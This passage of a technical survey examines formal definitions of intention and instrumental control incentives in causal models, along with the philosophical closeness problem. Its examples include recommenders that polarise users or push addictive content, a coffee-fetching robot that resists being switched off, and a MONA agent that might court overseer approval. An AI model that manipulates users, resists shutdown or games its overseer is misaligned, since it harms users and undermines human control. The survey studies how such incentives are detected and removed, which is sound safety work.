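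Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this fits ordinary usage when the act's results are certain or nearly so. When the results depend on chance, people tend to say "hopes" instead. It sounds strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the $5,000,000 jackpot, or that a doctor intends a complete remission that has a 30% chance. They add that it may make sense to count every reasonably good outcome as hoped for, such as any prize over $10,000 or a remission of ten years. Definition 4.8 counts only the best outcome as intended, so a ticket buyer who wins the second prize did not intend to win it. Ashton calls this requirement "quite extreme", since an outcome can be good enough without being the best.

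It is less clear that a low probability should rule out intention. A fairly popular view in philosophy is that people can intend to do something only if they believe they probably will, but criminal lawyers have reason to reject this. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) uses an example from the legal literature, in which an assassin fires from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. If he hits, he intended to hit, because otherwise anyone could attempt long shots with impunity. Ashton's requirements for a definition therefore include that an intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely.

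Everyday judgment also seems to depend on more than the odds. In 1977 the philosopher Ronald Butler asked why we don't say that Brown intentionally rolled a six when he hoped for one and got it, but do say that he intentionally killed Smith when he put one cartridge in a six-chambered revolver, spun the chamber and fired. The chance is one in six in both cases. Nadelhoffer (2004), in *The Butler problem revisited*, put versions of the puzzle to undergraduates. Only 10% said that Brown rolled the six intentionally, while 92.5% said that he killed Smith intentionally. Part of the gap arises because rolling a six is a means and killing Smith is an end. When the question was about winning the dice game, which is also an end, 62.5% said that Brown did it intentionally. But when rolling a six would set off a bomb and kill Smith, 55% said that Brown rolled the six intentionally. Acting "intentionally"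 is not quite the same as aiming at an outcome, but the students' answers suggest that low probability alone doesn't explain why "intending" to win a lottery sounds odd.

### Guaranteeing an outcome only in some settings

Ward and colleagues ask in which settings an outcome was part of the agent's reason for choosing its policy, without requiring that the outcome be the best one. In one of their examples, a spy in an enemy navy knows whether a minefield lies to the east or the west and sends signals to lure submarines into it. The spy intentionally causes a submarine to go east when the mines are in the east, and west when they are in the west. If the signal does not arrive and the submarine chooses the minefield at random, the spy does not intentionally cause that outcome, because it would have happened anyway.

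To express this formally, they use *contextual interventions*. An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's equation in every setting. A contextual intervention replaces it only in a chosen set of settings, w:

```
V  =  the value V would have under the agent's actual policy,
      if the setting is in w

V  =  whatever V's own equation gives,
      if the setting is not in w
```

The variable may then depend on background variables that did not previously influence it, because they help determine whether the setting is in w.

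Definition 6 builds these interventions into the guarantee test. Suppose the agent follows policy π, and REF(π) is a reference set of other policies it could have followed. The agent *intentionally causes* the outcomes of the variables in O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that contains O, and for each variable V in Y there is a set of settings w(V). For every variable in O, this set of settings includes e.
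2. For some policy π̂ in REF(π),

```
EU(π)  ≤  EU(π̂, with each V in Y held at its value under π
              in the settings w(V))
```

3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

On the right-hand side, the agent follows π̂ throughout, but in the chosen settings the chosen outcomes take the values they would have under π. If every w(V) contains all the settings, the inequality is the one in definition 4.4. The new definition applies minimality to the settings as well as to the variables.

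This handles the surgeon example without referring to the best outcome. In the settings where the operation would work, guaranteeing survival makes not operating worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, which exceeds 2, so the surgeon intends survival. In the settings where the operation would fail, the patient dies whatever the surgeon does, so guaranteeing the death changes nothing and minimality excludes it.

### A recommender and its alternatives

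Ward and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends videos. Half of its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the system observes each user's preference. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. A user watches if the content matches their preference or is addictive, and otherwise doesn't. The system's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 if not.

Always showing addictive content has an expected utility of 1. Ward and colleagues conclude that a system with this policy intentionally causes users to watch, because any other policy would be just as good if users were guaranteed to watch. Whether this follows from definition 6 depends on the reference set. The helpful policy, which matches each user's preference, also has an expected utility of 1, so relative to it the inequality already holds (1 ≤ 1) with nothing guaranteed. The empty set therefore passes, no larger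 set is minimal, and the system intends nothing under the definition. This is partly reasonable, since the wish to make users watch does not explain a preference for addictive content over helpful content. But the helpful policy is also the natural baseline for someone investigating manipulation, and an investigator who used it with definition 6 would find no intention.

If the reference policy is to show everyone comedy, which has an expected utility of 0.5, there is no tie. The calculation is short:

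| Watching guaranteed when the user prefers | Expected utility of "always comedy" | At least 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | No |
| Comedy | 0.5 | No |
| Drama | 1 | Yes |
| Comedy and drama | 1 | Yes, but not minimal |

The system intentionally causes users to watch only when they prefer drama, because comedy fans would have watched under the reference policy too. Relative to an "always drama" policy, however, it is comedy fans' watching that has to be guaranteed. Adding that policy to the reference set therefore gives the result Ward and colleagues state, that the system intends both kinds of user to watch.

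In another example, users sometimes fall asleep with the app on, which counts as watching whatever the system recommends. Suppose 40% of users are awake and prefer comedy, 40% are awake and prefer drama, and 20% are asleep. "Always comedy" is now worth 0.6, and guaranteeing that drama fans watch raises it to 1. Guaranteeing that sleeping users "watch" adds nothing, because they already do. Minimality therefore excludes the settings in which the user is asleep, so the system does not intend for sleeping users to "watch".

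### Two objections to choosing the best outcome

Ward and colleagues use the example of the sleeping user to object that definition 4.8 can count an agent as intending an outcome it cannot influence, and can leave out the outcome that was the agent's actual reason. They say the best outcome for the recommender is a sleeping user, so under definition 4.8 the recommender intends users to watch only when they are asleep.

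The objections only work if sleeping with the app on is a separate outcome that is better than watching. If users can only watch or not watch, definition 4.8 picks "watch" and does not distinguish between settings. In the modified example, watching is worth 1, and a sleeping user leaves the app running all night, which is worth 2. The addictive policy is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and "always comedy" is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The system intends to affect what the user does, because fixing that variable in every setting makes "always comedy" worth 1.2 as well. The variable's possible values under the addictive policy are "watch" and "asleep", and definition 4.8 picks "asleep" because fixing it gives the higher value. The system therefore counts as intending users to be asleep, which it has no power over, but not as intending them to watch, which is what it chose addictive content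 to achieve. Under definition 6, it intends drama fans to watch and does not intend anyone to fall asleep.

The spy example raises a similar problem. Suppose the mines are in the east with probability 0.6 and in the west otherwise, and a submarine that reaches them is worth 1 to the spy. Fixing the submarine's course at east gives the spy an expected utility of 0.6, while fixing it at west gives 0.4. Under definition 4.8, the spy's policy is therefore aimed at sending submarines east, even on days when the mines are in the west.

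Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can partly answer these objections, because they wrote their definition mainly for single acts, judged by the probabilities the agent has just before acting. A spy who already knows the mines are in the west would see no value in sending a submarine east, and definition 4.8 would then select west. Similarly, a recommender that can see its user is asleep does not intend to affect what the user does, since every recommendation has the same result. The objections apply when someone evaluates a whole policy, or when the agent cannot tell which setting it is in. Both are common with trained systems, because training selects a policy rather than a single act.

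### Intended outcomes and actual causes

Ward and colleagues prove several results about definition 6, one of which uses Halpern's account of actual causation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain that account with an example about two children. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy also has a rock and would have thrown it if she hadn't. The bottle would have shattered either way, yet Suzy's throw caused it to shatter. Halpern's account gets this result by holding other facts fixed, in this case that Billy didn't throw. With that fixed, the bottle stays whole if we remove Suzy's throw.

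On this account, a decision is an actual cause of an outcome in a setting if both occur and the outcome would have been different under some other decision, possibly with certain other variables held at their actual values.

By Theorem 7, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The proof relies on the set of settings being minimal, meaning that no setting can be dropped from it. If the reference policy would have led to the same outcome in setting e, guaranteeing the outcome there would change nothing, and e could be dropped. The reference policy must therefore have led to a different outcome in e, so the decision made a difference.

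Under Corollary 8, an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a given setting if that outcome would be the same under every policy. Ward and colleagues derive this from the theorem, arguing that a decision cannot be an actual cause of something that no other decision would have changed. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts their definition as its account of intent and lists both properties among the definition's consequences.

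The proof has a gap, however. Guaranteeing an unchanged outcome makes no difference *by itself*, but it can make a difference when the definition guarantees another variable at the same time. A variant of the insurance adviser shows how. The program earns 10 from each anxious user, loses 10 for each complaint and pays 1 to send the alarming message. The alarming message makes users anxious, and the plain one leaves them calm. Users complain only when their mood doesn't fit the message. A calm user who got the alarming message complains of scaremongering, and an anxious user who got the plain one complains that nobody warned them. In practice, therefore, nobody complains under either message. The alarming message is worth 9, and the plain message fares as follows:

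| Guaranteed under the plain message | Anxious? | Complains? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | 0 |
| Anxiety | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| No complaint | No | No | 0 |
| Anxiety and no complaint | Yes | No | 10 |

Only the last row reaches 9. The pair is minimal, so the program intentionally causes the absence of a complaint, even though no choice of message would have led to one. This contradicts Corollary 8. (The verdict itself is not absurd, because the alarming message lets the program profit from anxiety without provoking a complaint.)

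Theorem 7 still holds but needs a different proof. If we hold the user's anxiety fixed and switch to the plain message, the user complains, so the alarming message is an actual cause of there being no complaint. In general, we hold fixed all the other variables that the definition guarantees in that setting. Suzy's throw shows why the corollary does not follow from the theorem, since it caused the bottle to shatter although the bottle would have shattered whatever she did. Definition 6 thus removes the sleeping-user problem, but in some cases an agent can still intend an outcome it cannot change. These cases need at least two guaranteed variables whose effects cancel out when nothing is held fixed.

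Proposition 9 states that an agent that intends to affect a variable under definition 4.4 also intentionally causes at least one of that variable's outcomes under definition 6. The proof starts with the variables from definition 4.4, guaranteed in every setting, and removes settings until no more can be removed. Ward and colleagues argue that at least one setting must remain for each variable, because a variable with none left would have been unnecessary from the start and therefore excluded by definition 4.4.

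That last step can fail because guaranteeing a variable in fewer settings can be better for the agent than guaranteeing it in all of them. Suppose the alarming message leads half of all users to buy insurance, which is worth 10 to the program, and the other half to cancel a policy, which costs it 8. The program cannot tell the two groups apart. The message also gets everyone to subscribe to a newsletter, which is worth 1, and it costs 0.5 to send. The alarming message is worth 5 − 4 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 in total, while the plain message has none of these effects and is worth 0.

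Under definition 4.4, guaranteeing either the insurance changes or the subscriptions alone makes the plain message worth 1, and guaranteeing both makes it worth 2, so the program intends to affect both. Under definition 6, it is possible to guarantee the purchases and leave out the cancellations, which makes the plain message worth 5. That is more than enough without the subscriptions, so no minimal choice includes them, and the program does not intentionally cause any of them. The older definition seems to give the better verdict here, because either the insurance changes or the subscriptions would have been reason enough to send the message.

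### Unlikely outcomes

Definition 6 handles some lotteries better than definition 4.8. In an unusually generous lottery, a $1 ticket might have a one-in-a-million chance of winning $5,000,000 and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of winning $20,000. For a buyer who cares only about the expected amount of money, the ticket is worth $5 + $2 − $1 = $6. If the jackpot were guaranteed without a ticket in the setting where the ticket would have won it, not buying would be worth $5, which is still less than buying. If both prizes were guaranteed in their own settings, not buying would be worth $7, which is more than buying. Under definition 6, the buyer therefore intends to win either prize, whereas under definition 4.8 the buyer intends to win only the jackpot.

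Ward and colleagues say that their definition meets Ashton's requirement about unlikely results, because an intended outcome may have any probability above zero. The definition does meet it for outcomes like the jackpot, which are a large part of the reason for acting, but not for every unlikely outcome the agent would welcome.

The simple adviser receives a reward of 10 for a purchase and a penalty of 1 for sending the alarming message, represented as separate utility nodes. In this example, there are three possible settings, with probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. The alarming message produces a purchase in all three, and the plain message never does. Only effects can be guaranteed, not the decision itself. The alarming message has an expected utility of 10 − 1 = 9. If the purchase were guaranteed in the two likely settings, the plain message would have an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 =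 9.9, which exceeds 9. No other pair of settings reaches 9, and adding the rare setting to the two likely ones would violate minimality. The program therefore never intends the purchase in the rare setting, even though it is the same kind of sale, produced in the same way.

The result is harder to accept in the case of an assassin. Suppose a skilled marksman values the victim's death at 10, and shooting lowers his utility by 1. He will hit the victim in still air (probability 0.5), in a light breeze (0.49) and in a strong gust (0.01). By the same arithmetic, if the gust comes and the victim dies, he did not intentionally cause the death. But suppose a poor marksman values the death at 1,000 and can hit the victim only with the help of the gust. His shot is worth 0.01 × 1,000 − 1 = 9, and guaranteeing the death in the gust would make not shooting worth 10, so he did intentionally cause the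 death. Ashton's requirement prevents an agent from denying intent because success was unlikely, but here the skilled marksman can deny intent because success was so likely in other conditions.

This gap arises because sending the alarming message carries a penalty of 1. Without the penalty, the message would be worth 10, and only guaranteeing the purchase in all three settings would match that value. With the penalty, the message is worth 9, so the guarantee can leave out settings with a total probability of up to 0.1.

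The result also depends on how finely the model divides chance outcomes into settings. Suppose it splits the two likely settings into 50 and 49 smaller ones, giving 100 settings with a probability of 0.01 each. Any 90 of them are enough to make the plain message worth 9, but 89 are not. Every setting belongs to some minimal set of 90, so the program now intends the purchase in all of them, including the one previously left out, even though neither the program nor its users have changed.

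Combining the reward and the cost in a single utility node has a similar effect. One can then guarantee a utility of 9 in each of the two likely settings, which makes the plain message worth 8.91, just short of what is needed. Guaranteeing the purchase in the rare setting raises this by 0.1 to 9.01, so the rare purchase is now part of a minimal set and counts as intended.

Kamm's weaker question is whether the absence of an outcome would give the agent *some* reason not to act. The answer depends less on these modelling choices. Without the purchase in the rare setting, the alarming message would be worth 0.1 less, which is a small reason not to send it however the model divides the other settings.

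## What the causal diagram alone can show

Every verdict so far has needed numbers, such as what a sale is worth or how likely a gust of wind is. An engineer auditing a recommendation system rarely has these numbers, but often knows which arrows belong in the causal diagram, because many arrows follow from the system's design. If the system earns reward for clicks, there is an arrow from clicks to utility, whatever a click is worth. Everitt and colleagues worked out what can be inferred from the diagram without the equations, using a concept close to intention that they call an *instrumental control incentive*.

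### Utility gained through one variable

The definition uses a nested counterfactual, which is an intervention that sets a variable to the value it would have in a second hypothetical. In the content-recommendation example, posts affect clicks both directly and through users' opinions. Here, the nested counterfactual is the number of clicks the system would get if users saw the posts it actually shows but held the opinions that different posts would have given them.

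The numbers in this example are invented, because the paper gives none. Users start out moderate, and the system shows them either political or apolitical posts. Political posts polarise 60% of users, and apolitical posts polarise nobody. A polarised user clicks 9 times a day when shown political posts, and a moderate user clicks 4 times. Every user clicks 5 times a day when shown apolitical posts.

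| Posts shown | Opinions as they would be after | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Political posts | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7 |
| Apolitical | Apolitical posts | 5 |
| Political | Apolitical posts | 4 |

The optimal policy is to show political posts, for 7 clicks. The last row is the nested counterfactual. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, given what it observes, if the following holds for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d:

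```
E[U]  ≠  E[U, with X as it would be under d]
```

The two values, 7 and 4 clicks, differ, so the system has an incentive on opinion. The difference of 3 clicks is what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls a natural indirect effect. The direct effect of political posts is −1 click, because users who stay moderate click on them less than on apolitical posts. The system therefore gains 2 clicks overall, and only because it polarises users.

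The definition requires both that the agent can affect the variable and that the variable can affect the agent's utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) explains that an earlier definition required only that the agent would benefit from controlling the variable. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could achieve this. The recommender would benefit from choosing its users' *original* opinions, but it has no instrumental control incentive on them because its posts arrive too late to change them.

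### The path criterion

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. In the recommender's diagram, only clicks and the influenced opinions lie on such a path. Ward and colleagues prove that the same criterion applies to intention under their definition 6.

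Their Theorem 10 (soundness) states that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome of a variable only if a path leads from the agent's decision through that variable to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to the variable, the variable takes the same value under every policy. Guaranteeing that value changes nothing, so minimality excludes it. If no path leads from the variable to a utility node, guaranteeing the variable's value cannot affect utility, so minimality excludes it too. In the fork version of the insurance adviser example, no arrow leaves the user's anxiety, so the diagram alone shows that the adviser does not intentionally cause it.

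The gap in the proof of Corollary 8 does not affect this theorem. In the example with complaints, the message had to affect anxiety and anxiety had to affect complaints, and these two effects form a path from the decision to complaints.

Theorem 11 (completeness) states that if the path exists, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the effect intended. The proof constructs a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and everything else stays constant. Every variable on the path, including utility, therefore equals the agent's choice of 0 or 1. If any variable on the path is guaranteed to be 1, choosing 0 is then as good as choosing 1.

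Completeness means that no test using only the arrows can be sharper. A particular system with this diagram may still not intend the effect, because its equations may be quite different. Suppose the alarming message sells insurance both through its flood figures and through fear, and the user can choose how much cover to buy. D = 1 denotes the alarming message, A = 1 an anxious user, and P the value of the purchase to the program. Sending the alarming message still reduces the program's utility by 1, and the plain message gives a utility of 0.

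| | Figures do most of the work | Fear does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for the purchase | P = 9.5D + 0.5A | P = 0.5D + 9.5A |
| Alarming message | 9 | 9 |
| Alarming message, with anxiety as after the plain one | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| Plain message, with anxiety guaranteed | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Incentive on anxiety? | Yes | Yes |
| Anxiety intended? | No | Yes |

An effect cannot be intended if the diagram lacks the required path. Both columns have the same diagram, and the program behaves identically in both, so finding a path is not enough to show that an effect is intended, and further analysis is needed.

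### Where incentive and intention differ

Intention concerns why an agent chose a particular policy over its alternatives, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns whether any optimal policy would gain *or lose* utility through the variable. The definition uses ≠ rather than >, so it includes effects that the agent would be better off without. Suppose political posts worsen users' opinions of the site. Users would make 8 clicks on political posts if their opinions stayed the same, but they make only 6 because their opinions change. They make 5 clicks on apolitical posts in any case, so the system still shows political posts. It has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, since 6 ≠ 8, but it loses 2 clicks through the change in opinion, which is not part of its reason for showing the posts.

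The polarising recommender is harder to judge because the two tests give different results. Without the polarisation, political posts would get 4 clicks and apolitical posts would get 5, so by the removal test the system intends to polarise users. But if users were going to become polarised anyway, apolitical posts would still get only 5 clicks, fewer than the 7 that political posts get now. By the guarantee test, then, the polarisation is a side effect, as the guests' help was in Kamm's party example.

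The result of the guarantee test changes if the system has another option. Suppose that only clicks made after opinions have formed are counted, and that the system could show apolitical posts first and political ones later. This policy would normally bring in 4 clicks, but with the polarisation guaranteed it would bring in 7, as many as the actual policy. The polarisation is then intended under the test. The incentive is present with or without the extra option, so it is the safer warning sign for this kind of manipulation.

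An agent can also intend an effect on which it has no instrumental control incentive, because the incentive must hold for *every* optimal policy. In Ward and colleagues' video recommender, matching each user's taste and showing everyone addictive content are both optimal. Suppose addictive videos create a craving, and users watch if the video suits their taste or if they have the craving. The taste-matching policy gets everyone to watch with or without the craving, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on it. But if the system shows everyone addictive videos, it intentionally makes drama fans crave them, relative to a policy of always showing comedy. This is because always showing comedy would do just as well if drama fans were guaranteed to have the craving. The craving still meets the path criterion, because it lies on a path to utility.

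Everitt and colleagues describe the 2015 definition of intention as more refined than their concept of an incentive, because it picks out only the nodes that determine the optimal policy, but they think it is not formal enough. The two concepts also give different results for some self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Changing the objective

The path criterion is most useful to designers, who can change the diagram. Carey and colleagues point out that the incentive on opinion needs two links, one from posts to opinions and one from opinions to the objective. Designers can do little about the first, since anything people read may influence them. They can remove the second by rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, using a separate model of the user's original opinions. The main arrows are then:

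```
ORIGINAL
  Posts ──> Influenced opinions ──> Clicks (utility)
  Posts ──────────────────────────> Clicks (utility)

REDESIGNED
  Posts ──> Influenced opinions
  Posts ──> Predicted clicks (utility)
  Original opinions ──> Opinion model ──> Predicted clicks (utility)
```

The diagram now has no arrows leading out of the influenced opinions. With the earlier figures, an accurate model of moderate users predicts 4 clicks for political posts and 5 for apolitical ones, so the system shows apolitical posts and polarises nobody. The company gets 5 clicks per user instead of 7.

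The redesign also depends on how the company trains the click predictor. If the training data come from people already polarised by months of political posts, the predictor may predict 7 clicks for political posts, and the system will go on showing them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on posts offered individually, and Carey and colleagues suggest showing each user only one post. Carey and colleagues also warn that removing the incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it.

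### Path-specific objectives

A more general method keeps the original reward but counts only the part that reaches the agent by acceptable paths. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this method for "delicate" parts of the environment, which are hard to specify a good reward for and easy for an agent to harm deliberately. Political beliefs are one example. Designers may be unable to say which beliefs a recommender should encourage, and may think it wrong to encourage any.

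The method scores each action by the utility it would bring if the delicate variable developed as it would have under a default action. If opinion is the delicate variable and apolitical posts are the default, political posts score 4 and apolitical ones score 5. The 4 is the nested counterfactual from the first table, so the training objective includes the same quantity that was used to identify the incentive.

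In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and earns 10. The path-specific objective evaluates every plan as though the person stayed on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, so it still responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

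The designers must choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues propose that they either simulate a trusted policy, apply a rule for how the delicate variable normally changes, or freeze the variable at its current value. Freezing is the simplest option, but it suits only variables that would change little anyway. In each case, the value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

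The method has other drawbacks. The agent gives up reward on purpose, such as by accepting 1 instead of 10. Experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific part of effects that take more than one step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Designers also have to decide which variables are delicate, which is partly an ethical decision. They then have to observe those variables, which is difficult for something like belief.

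A system with no incentive to influence users' opinions can still influence them, because the arrow from posts to opinions is still there. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. They treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build users' loyalty. All three defaults slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

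They therefore add a third condition, stability, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate variable are unlikely to harm it. Without stability, the redesigned recommender could still polarise users. Suppose moderate users made 6 clicks on political posts instead of 4, with the other figures unchanged. The redesigned system would then choose political posts for their direct appeal, 6 clicks against 5, and would polarise 60% of users, as the original system did, though now as a side effect.

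### Relying on the diagram

These conclusions depend on the diagram having the right arrows. An unnecessary arrow may cause a false alarm, and a missing one can lead to the wrong conclusion that a system does not intend an effect. Observing the system may not reveal the mistake. For example, Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams that predict the same statistics under every policy, although only one contains the arrow that creates the incentive. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, likewise states that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model. Even a correct diagram does not show which of two incentives is stronger, and diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

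Theorem 10 concerns the agent's own model and the utility it actually pursues, which may differ from the designers' diagram. Even if designers have removed the link from opinions to reward, a system that wrongly believes the link still exists could try to change opinions. If predicted and real clicks rarely differed during training, the system may also have learned to pursue real clicks, which restores the path from opinions to reward.

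The theorems cover a single decision. When there are several, the usual approach is to fix the policy for the later ones and treat them as ordinary variables, but the result can then depend on the policy assumed. Suppose the insurance adviser first sends a message and later makes an offer. It has a reason to frighten users now if it plans to offer anxious users more expensive cover, but it may have none if it will make everyone the same offer. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) applies an older graphical test that shows when the best policy for one decision cannot depend on the policy for another. The test helps in solving such models, but it is not a criterion for control incentives.

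*MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to reinforcement learning one action at a time. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, so any concern for the long term has to come from the overseer. The paper's Theorem 3.1 states that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on the state its action leads to, the immediate reward and the approval. Because the proof uses the path criterion, it establishes which incentives are absent, but shows only that the others are possible.

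A recommender trained this way would not be rewarded for clicks next month from users it polarises today, unless the overseer approved of the posts for that reason. It could still have an incentive to choose posts that merely look good to the overseer, because the diagram still contains the path through approval.

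## Means, by-products and the choice of variables

Any variable on a path from an agent's decision to its utility could be a means to something the agent wants. The guarantee test can identify the actual means because fixing a variable also brings about its downstream effects. In the chain version of the insurance adviser example, the anxiety counts as intended because guaranteeing it leads to the purchase even when the adviser sends the plain message.

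### A robot that resists being switched off

Ashton lists this pattern among his requirements for a legal definition of intent and calls it means-end consistency. An agent that directly intends a final result also directly intends any intermediate results that its actions must bring about first. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. They conclude that it intends all these steps, because it could skip any step that was certain to happen anyway.

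Suppose the robot gains 10 units of utility from the coffee and loses 1 for each step, and someone will switch it off unless it resists. The full plan, including the resistance, yields 7. If the robot were certain to stay on, the same plan without the resistance would yield 8, so the robot intends to stay on. It gets no utility from staying on in itself, and intends it only as a means to the coffee.

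This verdict comes from comparing the plan with one that omits a single step. If the only alternative in the reference set is to do nothing, staying on produces no coffee by itself. The three steps still pass the test together, because doing nothing is worth 10 when all three are guaranteed, and no two are enough. But a coarser model might have variables only for staying on and for the coffee, and treat the rest of the work as part of the robot's decision. In that model the robot does not intend to stay on, because guaranteeing the coffee is sufficient, while doing nothing is still worth 0 if only staying on is guaranteed. An auditor looking for this kind of aim should therefore include "do the task but don't resist" among the alternatives.

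Guaranteeing a variable's value changes its effects but not its causes. Jonathan Bennett reached the same rule without equations in *Morality and Consequences*, lectures published in 1981. He compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, with a tactical bomber, who destroys a factory and knows that the raid will kill just as many civilians. He asks whether each man would have called off his raid if he had believed that no civilians would die.

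The answer depends on which other beliefs change too. If nothing else changes, neither man calls off his raid, because the terror bomber still believes that morale will fall. If every causally connected belief changes, both do, because the tactical bomber infers that a raid without deaths must have missed the factory. The two men differ only if we work out the consequences of there being no deaths and leave the causes alone. Then the terror bomber calls off his raid and the tactical bomber doesn't. An intervention in a structural causal model has exactly this effect. (Bennett himself could not see why anyone should attach moral weight to so delicate a difference.)

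### Hitting and killing on the loop

In the loop version of the trolley problem, the trolley stops before it reaches the five people only because it hits the man on the loop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model this with separate variables for the hit, the man's death and the trolley's stopping. The hit causes the other two, so the death and the rescue are on separate branches of the model.

Let saving the five be worth 5, the man's death −1, and the act of pulling the lever itself −0.1. Pulling the lever is then worth 3.9 in total. The table shows how much not pulling it would be worth if various effects were guaranteed.

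| Guaranteed without pulling the lever | Hit and death separate | Hit and death merged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The man is hit | 4 | (same variable as death) |
| The man dies | −1 | 4 |
| The trolley stops | 5 | 5 |

If the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, the agent intends to hit the man and stop the trolley, but not to kill him, because his death without a collision would not stop the trolley. If one variable covers both the hit and the death, the agent does intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the merged model is appropriate for someone who "cannot even imagine" hitting the man without killing him, and they accept that intention depends on the choice of variables.

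Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had already used the removal test to conclude that the agent in the loop case does not intend the man's death, since the agent would still throw the switch if the trolley hit the man without killing him. They suggest that an intention to harm could explain why people judge the loop case less permissible than the ordinary side track. Given their conclusion about the death, this explanation works only if being hit by a trolley counts as harm in itself.

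### The closeness problem

This difficulty is older than the formal definitions. The doctrine of double effect relies on distinguishing intended harm from merely foreseen harm. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) considers harm that is not quite the means but is very close to it. A fat man leading a party of potholers gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. They have a stick of dynamite, and might argue that they don't want to kill him, only to blast him out of the cave. Foot calls this version of the doctrine ridiculous, but admits that its defenders will have trouble explaining where to draw the line.

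If "out of the way" and "dead" are separate variables, the guarantee test implies that the potholers do not intend the man's death, because a dead man would still block the exit. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) describes the general worry that intentions may be so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever needs to intend harm.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to avoid the question of whether the agent intends the harm itself. His version of the doctrine counts against any choice in which the agent directly intends to affect someone in a way that will harm them. In a causal model, one would look for an intended variable that concerns the victim, then check whether harm lies downstream of it. The loop case meets this test because the agent intends the man to be hit, and his death follows from that. The ordinary side-track case does not, because the agent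 intends nothing for the man.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that the closeness problem returns. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library, so he gets Sam to leave with a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse. On the way there, Sam dies in an accident with a drunken driver. Jack intended to move Sam and harm followed, but the doctrine is hardly about agents like Jack. One could require the harm to come from the exact aspect of what the agent intended that served his purpose. That would clear Jack, who needed Sam out of the library but not on the road, but it would also clear the terror bomber, who needed the civilians only to *seem* dead, which special effects might have achieved.

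Quinn's wording does not require that the agent foresaw the harm. If it did, Jack's act would not count as direct agency, and the bomber's still would. But so would the act of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades, although defenders of double effect usually count his death as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that if Quinn is right and the soldier's act is a permissible case of direct agency, there is reason to doubt that double effect explains why it is permissible. The same entry reports that no clear resolution of the closeness problem has emerged.

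Merging the hit and the death into one variable does not solve the problem either, because death can itself be split. Bennett points out that the terror bomber needs the civilians to be out of action only long enough for people to believe they are dead and for the war to end sooner. One variable could represent whether they are out of action until then, and another whether they remain so afterwards. Guaranteeing the first is enough to lower morale, which guaranteeing the second does nothing to achieve. By this reasoning, the bomber does not intend anyone's permanent death.

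Banning this kind of variable splitting would give the wrong answer in other cases. Bennett imagines a political leader who breaks up a trade union so that it cannot call a strike in December. The leader knows that the union will never recover, but would have done the same if it were going to recover in January. It seems right to say that he intended only a month of disarray. The two cases have the same structure and differ only in how we react to them.

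### Whose distinctions count

A natural reply is that the right variables are the ones the agent itself distinguishes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's remark about an agent who cannot imagine the hit without the death suggests this, and Bennett credits the philosopher Gilbert Harman with a general version. If someone thinks of two effects only as a single unit, we should not say that they intend one and not the other, even if they would have acted for the sake of one alone.

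The reply fits the idea that intention depends on the agent's own model, and it rules out distinctions that only a philosopher would draw. Bennett answers that it rules out little else, because an agent registers a distinction as soon as they think of it, even on a whim or when asked the test question. A bomber who once daydreamed about his victims coming back to life after the war would then not intend their deaths, while a less imaginative colleague on the same raid would. It is hard to believe that the daydream affects anyone's guilt. The reply is more plausible as an account of what explains the choice, provided that the distinction has to play a part in the agent's planning and not just occur to the agent.

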